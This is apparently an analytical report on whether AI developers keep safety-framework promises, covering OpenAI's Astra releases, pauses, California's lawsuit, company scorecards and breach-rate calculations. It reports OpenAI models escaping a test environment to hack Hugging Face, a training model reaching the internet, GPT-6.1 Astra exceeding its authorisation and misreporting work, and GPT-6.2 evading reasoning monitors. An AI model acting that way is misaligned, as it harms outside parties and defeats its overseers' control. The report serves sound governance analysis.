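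Under OpenAI's reading of the clause, the company also made a firm duty depend on long-range autonomy, an ability it could not reliably detect. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the current framework, listed long-range autonomy as a research category, meaning an area that might pose severe risks but for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced tests. In February 2026, the company still had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

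OpenAI also handled doubt in opposite ways in a single release. For cybersecurity, doubt was enough for OpenAI to apply the High safeguards. For autonomy, it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, especially since an older, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

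OpenAI's position has some merit, because the description next to the disputed requirement mentions autonomy, and it makes sense to ask whether a model can act by itself for long periods before guarding against that. The Midas Project probably has the better reading of the list of required actions, but the outcome remains disputed because nobody with authority has interpreted the list. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a release. California's Attorney General could take it to court afterwards, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

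### Models without a public classification

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI was using only internally. Several safety experts said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that the unreleased model seemed to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. If it had, the halt clause would have applied even though the public had no access to the model, because OpenAI had promised safeguards for Critical models "irrespective of deployment plans".

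The first of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical requires zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened systems. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models met this criterion on a plain reading, since they had worked through a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits together. But he conceded that "all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. One intrusion is also weak evidence that a model could do the same to many hardened systems.

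The second criterion, a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone, fits the incident better, since no human had directed the models to attack Hugging Face. Whether it applies would depend on whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack strategy was novel, and OpenAI's definition gives no test for either.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the classification, and said it would publish a technical report after a review. On August 7, OpenAI said it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it did not name the unreleased model. On September 1, it called a different model, Astra, the first it had designated Critical. OpenAI therefore seems never to have placed the July model at that level. Neither statement explains why, so it is unclear whether the company compared the model with the definition of Critical and found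 that it fell short, or never made the comparison.

Johnston made a second charge, which OpenAI could not answer with its February argument. A model that runs by itself for days has long-range autonomy in any ordinary sense of the term. Even under OpenAI's reading of its framework, a High model with that ability needs misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment.

It remains unclear whether running a model in a test counts as deploying it. This matters because a promise that takes effect at deployment offers little help against harm during testing. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, judging from retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Those safeguards were not running where the models were. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated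 its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

Google's missing classification was for a product that customers were already using. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

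When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's further evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model and that the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

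She may be right, but the case against Google does not depend on whether she is, because a score that nearly triples looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. Google's better defence is that it had promised only to evaluate, not to publish, and that it did evaluate the update. If so, it kept its promise, but nobody outside the company could check that it had.

Gallagher takes her examples from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. She does not discuss Meta, but that omission is not evidence that Meta kept or broke its promises.

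### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI officially placed at its highest cyber level. The decisions followed quickly on each other:

- August 7, 2026: OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model with tools.
- August 18: Many Astra workloads were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned training run.
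- August 28: OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.
- September 1: OpenAI named Astra Critical and described the safeguards it had prepared.
- September 3: OpenAI published the system card and began the release, with access to the most advanced cyber functions limited to a small group of testers.

The evidence for the classification was stronger than for any earlier OpenAI model. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke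 out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

This is still evidence from a few systems, while the definition refers to many. OpenAI judged the results as a whole and did not require literal proof. If it had, it could have kept Astra at High, much as it could have kept the July model there by reading "all severity levels" strictly.

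OpenAI halted only part of the work on Astra, and smaller training runs continued through August under stricter controls. If the duty to halt development began on August 7, when the company could no longer rule out the Critical level, OpenAI complied only if those controls already met a Critical standard. If the duty began with the formal finding on September 1, four days after OpenAI restarted the large run, the company could argue that no halt was due because it had by then described the safeguards it thought necessary.

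OpenAI had restricted work on Astra for weeks before it made the designation, so the order of events is not a sign of bad faith. But nobody outside the company can be confident that the strictest rule in its framework ever stopped anything.

For the release itself, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, both from people misusing Astra and from the model acting without authorisation. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5 percent. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts with the same chance of success, at least one would get through with probability

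1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds other layers, including closer monitoring of high-risk accounts and classifiers that inspect conversations. The refusal rate alone therefore cannot show whether the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI tested for unauthorised action with traps modelled on the July incident. In these tests, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra already highly aware of when it is being evaluated.

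By OpenAI's own account, it kept the promise in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project's complaint was about another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet the new laws. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to place the model in one of three risk tiers for each. In the framework, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

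The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for three releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no mention of the tiers in the system cards. OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance and repeated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

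That reply does not explain the missing tiers. The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so an assessment under it cannot simply replace a loss-of-control assessment. OpenAI did report on related matters. According to its table of contents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 50 pages on alignment and on how well monitors can detect misbehaviour, with sections on external tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI could argue that this work amounts to a loss-of-control assessment under another name.

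But each tier comes with its own set of mitigations, so without the label nobody can check whether OpenAI applied the right set. SB 53 also requires a company to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new release. This makes the September complaint stronger than the February one, which was a dispute over the meaning of a sentence. Here, readers can see that the tiers are absent. OpenAI's best remaining defence would be that it assigned the tiers internally and had not promised to publish them.

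### What caused the pauses

Some of the most cautious decisions of 2026 had little to do with thresholds. To tell whether a written threshold caused a company to hold back, it helps to look at what the company found just before it acted and whether its policy required any action in response.

| Restraint | What came before it | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out its threshold | Yes |
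| Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model proved very good at finding software flaws | No, Anthropic had no cyber threshold |
| Two-week pause in training at OpenAI, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face incident | Probably not |
| Stricter controls on Astra, from August 7, 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | In large part |
| Pause in training at OpenAI, September 2026 | A model in training reached the internet | No |
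| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on honesty and staying within scope | OpenAI cited none |

In its post of August 18, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and evidence that Astra might be Critical. Each reason probably explains different measures. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later said this pause began with the incident. The evidence about Astra led to further measures, including the strictest security for all work on that model.

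OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. That burden makes it hard to dismiss the pause as a gesture. But OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework, in effect admitting that its thresholds had not covered the danger that made it pause.

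The September pause followed the same pattern. On September 20, a research model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

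An 11-day pause would have ended in early October, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) said that, as of mid-November, training had "only recently" resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. Either way, OpenAI alone decided when it was confident enough to resume. No one could have accused it of restarting too early, because it had not said in advance which safeguards would be enough.

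### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On September 28, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 was less likely to give up than earlier models, but it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

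These safety problems are also product faults, since a customer does not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, placed the decision in the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also distinguished GPT-6.1 from the models whose training it had paused the week before. It did not cite a capability threshold in any of its reported explanations.

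An unwritten standard can still prevent harm, and OpenAI gave up a release less than a month after the previous one. In KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called the decision a welcome sign, but he wanted independent regulators to verify safety as well. The decision applied only to external deployment, and OpenAI hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base.

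The next model shows why an unwritten standard is hard to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and classified it as Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement, the first external release at that level. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

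Incomplete reporting was one of the objections to GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept GPT-6.2, whose lapses could be milder or easier to control. But without published limits, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

The day after that release, OpenAI described how it now makes deployment decisions. A model starts in research, where staff train and test it without live internet access. It then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. Each move requires a safety review of whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it would gain. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools. IT之家 reports that a new control room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order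 to stop.

OpenAI is also developing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is acceptably safe. The guidelines thezvi quotes include a record of dissenting views and approval by senior leaders, among them the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI describes the full version as an aspiration it is still working towards.

Unlike thresholds, a review at every stage applies to a model whatever its classification. It could catch a model such as GPT-6.1, whose problem was its behaviour more than its abilities, and it also covers the period before deployment, when the July incident happened. But a reviewer's finding that protections are "sufficient" is much harder to contradict than a score above 50 percent. OpenAI also says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, which leaves unclear when it must.

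### What regulators have found

No regulator has publicly settled any of these disputes, though California has gone furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. The department's announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

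Bonta called the incident "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also alleges OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* distinguishes from confirmed cyberattacks.

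OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the company's published reports and its efforts to understand and address misaligned behaviour. The fact that other developers have the same problem may be relevant to what a court should order, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

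The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a community. The state asks for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. Bonta's other requests matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. He wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

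The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. But the charges reported in the press concern testing, access to other organisations' systems and misleading statements, not the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing risk tiers for Astra. A ruling in California's favour could therefore still leave the Midas Project's two complaints undecided. When Bonta filed the suit, IBTimes UK noted that no court had yet ruled on whether OpenAI had violated the law.

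## Measuring the gap across companies

A handful of disputed releases cannot show whether one developer keeps its promises more often than another, because critics mostly investigate releases that already look suspicious. Several groups have scored AI companies more systematically, but their scores measure three different things:

- the quality of the promise, or how much a company's policy commits it to do;
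- disclosure, or how much the company publishes about its practices;
- conduct, or what the company did.

Scoring a company's pledge helps estimate how far the pledge falls short of the goal. Outsiders can measure how far the company's conduct departs from its pledge only as far as its disclosures allow.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, a team at SaferAI, scored the promises in twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. For each criterion a framework could earn anything from 0 percent, if it did not mention the subject, to 100 percent, if it met the highest standard. A firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally towards the total:

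- **Risk identification:** finding the dangers to look for.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into measurable thresholds.
- **Risk treatment:** choosing safeguards and checking that they work.
- **Risk governance:** settling who decides, who checks and what the company publishes.

The last column of this table shows what a company would score if it adopted the best existing clause on every criterion.

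| Area | Median | Highest score | Best clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI one percentage point behind Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis the weakest area because ten of the twelve companies scored below 22 percent on it, and even combining the companies' best clauses would yield only 39 percent. Risk identification had a slightly lower median score, however. Almost no company described a way to search for dangers it had not already listed.

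All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, so OpenAI is not unusual in leaving this undefined. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues caution that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they describe their criteria, drawn from much older industries, as an aspirational benchmark. That explains why no company scored close to 100 percent, but it doesn't fully excuse the median company, which would triple its score by adopting clauses its competitors had already written.

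The ranking is less reliable than the percentages suggest. Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of its governance score. Across the other three areas, OpenAI averages 33 percent and Anthropic 29 percent. G42 of the United Arab Emirates ranks third with 24 percent, and the paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The choice of companies also affects the median. Stelling and colleagues name six other companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so. Counting each as zero would lower the median from 18 to 13.5 percent.

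These scores are now out of date, at least for Anthropic, because the team assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company withdrew its pledge to pause. Companies also earn points for including a clause, regardless of its quality, so a threshold set too high to catch anything can still earn points. The scores also don't reflect whether companies keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to share evaluation results, but this did not affect its framework's score.

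### What companies disclose

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had kept eight earlier commitments to the White House. Fifteen companies made them in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, paying outsiders to report flaws, and publishing what models can and cannot do.

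The team split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement.

On average, the companies satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 of 30, or 83.3 percent, and Apple worst with 13.3 percent. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17 percent and a score of zero for 11 of the 16 companies. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent for this average, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators.)

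Despite the paper's title, these figures mainly measure disclosure. A zero means the search did not find enough public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, which accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. For the other 23, a company could have kept its promise in private and still scored zero.

The result for weight protection depends heavily on how one interprets companies' silence. The study scored 16 companies on three indicators, and 8 of the 48 scores were positive. The companies kept 17 percent of this commitment if silence means failure, and all of it if every silent company had good security that it did not describe. The true figure is surely in between, but the study cannot narrow the range. Companies also have a decent reason for silence here, since a detailed account of their defences could help someone steal the weights.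 Some of the 11 companies that scored zero largely don't develop models and may have few weights to protect.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems but think it fair to judge public promises by public evidence. They note that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so others could probably disclose more without harm. This is a good argument for demanding disclosure, but not evidence that the silent companies left their weights unprotected.

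The method can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. Fourteen of the 16 received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The average score was 92 percent across all 16 companies, but 84 percent among the eight that made such models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. The true share of promises kept could therefore be lower than 53 percent.

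Companies in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, while the others averaged 41 percent. The members may have better practices, or they may simply be large companies that publish more. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to show how they comply, in a form that others can verify. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page partly does this by organising its pledges and related work by topic, but the page is the company's own account.

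### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines promises, disclosure and conduct into one grade. The fourth edition, published in July and still the latest in mid-October, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies using public documents, news reports and survey responses from the companies themselves. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades.

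The descriptions in the second column are approximate, since several areas contain more than one kind of evidence.

| Area (number of indicators) | What it mainly measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (4) | Promises | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Information sharing (10) | Disclosure | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Risk assessment (6) | Conduct: testing before release | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
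| Current harms (9) | Conduct and results: safety tests, incidents, military use | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | Company structure, whistleblowing | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Existential safety (4) | Strategy, research and internal controls | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Overall (37) | A mixture | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

Of the four remaining companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

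None of the 37 indicators, as the Institute describes them, compares a company's releases with its own thresholds. The indicator for the Seoul commitments covers whether companies developed the frameworks they promised. The risk assessment area comes closer, because it covers the tests a company carried out rather than those it promised. But a company could test a model thoroughly, find that it had crossed a threshold, release it without the required safeguards, and still do well in that area.

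Even the areas that cover conduct rely largely on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute cannot independently verify the companies' claims and assumes that official reports are true. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, and for the first time xAI did not.

Changes in grades between editions also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C after the winter 2025 edition, but by then the Institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. OpenAI's conduct may have worsened, but the lower grade alone is not enough evidence of that.

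The graders' clearest finding about commitments was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The finding is evidence of a wider gap between goals and pledges, but it doesn't measure how often the companies broke the pledges they still had.

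The mixture also explains why rankings differ. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained firmer commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models. The index puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall, partly because it also counts testing, research and transparency. Neither ranking shows whether the companies kept their promises.

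### Reviewing compliance from inside

Someone with access to a company's records could directly compare its conduct with its promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent reviewer might do this. It distinguishes this kind of review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk. A company with a very weak framework could still pass a compliance review, because the review only checks whether the company follows it.

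They describe three methods. A hypothetical clause can illustrate how the methods differ. It requires a developer to have "robust safeguards against misuse" in place before releasing a dangerous model.

The simplest method is for a reviewer to read the promise as the company wrote it, look at the evidence and decide whether the company complied. This needs little preparation and keeps to the words the public saw, but two reviewers could easily disagree about what a term like "robust" requires.

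With a control framework, the reviewer translates the clause into specific controls and checks whether each is present. The list might require the company to complete a jailbreak test before release, have a named executive approve the results, and run a misuse filter on all public traffic from the first day. Reviewers are more likely to agree about such items, and the company can see exactly what it missed. But whoever writes the list decides how strict the promise is, and a filter can be present without working well.

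A reviewer using a process maturity framework divides the promise into processes, such as testing safeguards or approving releases, and checks whether each has reached a target level of maturity. A process would rank higher if staff document, repeat and improve it than if they improvise it each time. This can expose weaknesses before they lead to a breach. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular release broke a promise, because a company with mature processes can still approve a bad release and a disorganised one can comply by luck.

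Homewood and colleagues suggest grading the text directly for a minimal review and using a control framework for more ambitious ones. The most thorough review would also draw on internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code, none of which Wang and colleagues had access to.

Such access does not guarantee a correct result. An auditor that wants to keep a large client may be too lenient, and employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation or want a profitable release to go ahead. A reviewer may also conclude that there is too little information to determine whether the company complied. Homewood and colleagues propose that reviewers identify clauses that are too vague to check, so the company can rewrite them.

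Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning compliance reviews. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic planned one about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could establish whether Anthropic published a risk report on time and obtained the required approvals, but not whether it was right to consider the risk acceptable. Anthropic required a separate external review of a risk report's reasoning only when the report covered a highly capable model and the public version left out important information.

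The clause on compliance reviews requires Anthropic to commission them but does not require it to publish them, and it is unclear whether any developer has published one. Until such reviews are public, the evidence on how often companies break their promises will be incomplete.

### Calculating a breach rate

In a hypothetical example, a developer makes 20 releases, 8 of which reach a threshold in its framework. It keeps its promise for 5 of those 8 and breaks it for 1. For the other 2, there is not enough public evidence to decide.

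The breach rate is the share of threshold-reaching releases for which the developer broke its promise. It is lowest if the developer kept its promise in both undetermined cases and highest if it broke it in both:

Lowest rate = 1 / 8 = 12.5 percent

Highest rate = (1 + 2) / 8 = 37.5 percent

An honest report would give this whole range. A disputed release counts as undetermined until someone with access or authority settles the dispute. The calculation excludes releases that a developer holds back for reasons unrelated to its thresholds.

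The result also depends on the denominator, the number of cases by which one divides.

| What the rate counts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that reached a threshold | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| All releases | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Only releases with a clear outcome | 1 of 6 (16.7%) | 1 of 6 (16.7%) |
| Separate duties, with three for each threshold-reaching release | 1 of 24 (4.2%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |

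The last row assumes that the developer broke one duty in the bad release and may have broken one in each undetermined release.

Dividing by all releases lets a developer improve its rate without changing how it treats its dangerous models. If the developer added 20 minor updates that came nowhere near a threshold, its rate would halve to between 2.5 and 7.5 percent. Leaving out the undetermined cases gives a single number but assumes that they resemble the others. That is doubtful, because a developer that kept its promise usually has more reason to publish the evidence. Counting duties separately helps identify which clauses fail, but it can make one serious failure look trivial.

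The 8 releases that reached a threshold are the best denominator for judging whether thresholds restrain a developer, because they are the only releases in which the promise required anything of the developer.

#### When the promise becomes weaker

If the developer had removed the duty just before the release that broke it, that release would have complied, and the breach rate would have fallen to between 0 and 2 of 8, or 0 to 25 percent. If the developer had instead raised the threshold so that the model no longer reached it, only 7 releases would have counted, and the rate would have been between 0 and 2 of 7, or 0 to 29 percent. In both cases, the developer would have released the same model with the same safeguards.

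Similarly, Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded thresholds for cyber tests in the company's draft framework, and that the final version, from August 2025, no longer contained those thresholds. This was not a breach, because a draft is not a binding promise, but a count that used only the final text would miss this case.

A policy revision that lowers the breach rate may still be an improvement in honesty. Discussing Anthropic's version 3.0, GovAI argued that it is better to be open about constraints "than to keep commitments that won't be followed in practice". It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Breach rates, like individual decisions, can be assessed under both versions of a policy. In the example, the rate would be 0 to 25 percent under the new version and 12.5 to 37.5 percent under the old one, with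 the difference due entirely to the revision.

If a developer has set no threshold for a danger, its breach rate for that danger is undefined, because there is nothing to divide by. Recording the rate as zero would give that developer the same credit as one that set a threshold and never breached it.

#### When a classification is missing

So far the example has assumed that everyone knows which 8 releases reached a threshold. Now suppose that the developer published no classification for 3 of the other 12. Each of the three might have stayed below the threshold, reached it and complied, or reached it and broken the promise. The rate is lowest if all three reached it and complied, together with the two undetermined releases:

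Lowest rate = 1 / (8 + 3) = 9 percent

It is highest if all three reached it and the developer broke its promise for those three and for the two undetermined releases:

Highest rate = (1 + 2 + 3) / (8 + 3) = 55 percent

Three missing classifications have widened the range from 25 percentage points to about 45. Counting them as releases below the threshold would hide the increase and give developers a reason not to classify their models.

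The range also partly protects against a developer concealing its worst case. If the developer in the original example had published no classification for the one release that broke the promise, the count of confirmed breaches would drop to zero, but the highest possible rate would still be 3 of 8, because the unclassified release might be a breach.

#### Comparing two developers

A second, hypothetical developer has 10 releases that reached a threshold. It kept its promise for 8 and broke it for 2, and it published enough to confirm every case, so its breach rate is exactly 20 percent. The first developer's rate is 12.5 percent if its undetermined cases count as kept and 37.5 percent if they count as broken, so this evidence is not enough to rank the two. A table that listed only confirmed breaches would penalise the second developer for being more open.

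Even perfect disclosure would leave a small sample. If a review cleared both undetermined releases, the first developer's record would be 1 breach in 8 decisions. By the Clopper–Pearson method, that record is compatible with an underlying breach rate between 0.3 and 53 percent, so even an accurate record of those 8 decisions would be a poor basis for predicting the next one.

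## Finding the cause in competition between developers

A breach rate measures how often a developer breaks its promises, but doesn't explain why. One explanation is that developers are in the same position as the students in Magdeburg, who wanted their group to be safe but gained by keeping their own chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a version of this explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he warns that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute.

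### Matching the game to the industry

Every step from a student game to a company is an inference, and some parts of the game fit better than others.

| In the Magdeburg game | In AI development | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips | The unknown level of capability at which a model could cause a catastrophe | Well, except that developers do not even know the range |
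| The 1 euro that each expensive chip costs | The revenue and lead that a developer loses by delaying a model or adding safeguards | Well in kind, though the size varies with each release |
| The 15 euros that every player loses | A catastrophe that ruins or shuts down every developer | Partly, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies |
| A pledge that nobody enforces | A safety framework | Partly, because California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework |

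The difference in who bears the loss should make developers less careful than the students. A student who kept an expensive chip bore a tenth of the expected damage, and the other players bore the rest. A developer that releases a dangerous model may bear far less than a tenth, because the damage would also fall on the public, who are not players.

### Where the match fails

In Magdeburg the group's safety depended on the total that all the players gave. With AI, a single developer's model may be enough to cause the harm. Suppose five developers each run an independent 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

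1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6 percent

If one developer removes its own risk entirely, the total falls to 7.8 percent, an improvement of 1.8 percentage points. But if each of the other four runs a 20 percent risk, the same effort improves the total by only

0.02 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.8 points

A developer's caution is therefore worth more when its rivals are cautious too. This moves the situation towards a coordination game.

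Unlike the students, however, developers may break a promise because they fear losing profit to their rivals. A student saved the same 1 euro per chip whatever the others did, but a developer that releases first also takes customers from its rivals, and one that waits may lose customers to them. This incentive is weaker when the dangerous model is also a poor product, as GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been.

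There are also fewer developers than students, and they are less evenly matched. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto considers two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominant at the frontier. Two companies can watch each other more easily than ten anonymous students could, which should help them cooperate. A company that is behind has less reason to join an agreement to slow down, because the agreement could keep it in second or fifth place. If competition is the cause, we would expect the leaders to propose restraint and the others to resist it.

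The Magdeburg groups played once for money, whereas developers make these decisions repeatedly. Repetition should help too, since a company can respond to a rival's broken promise at the next release. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, doubts that it helps much with AI. The mathematical results on repeated games require patient players, an endless series of rounds and actions that everyone can observe. Developers train their models in private, and a company that believes the race will end may not expect many more rounds.

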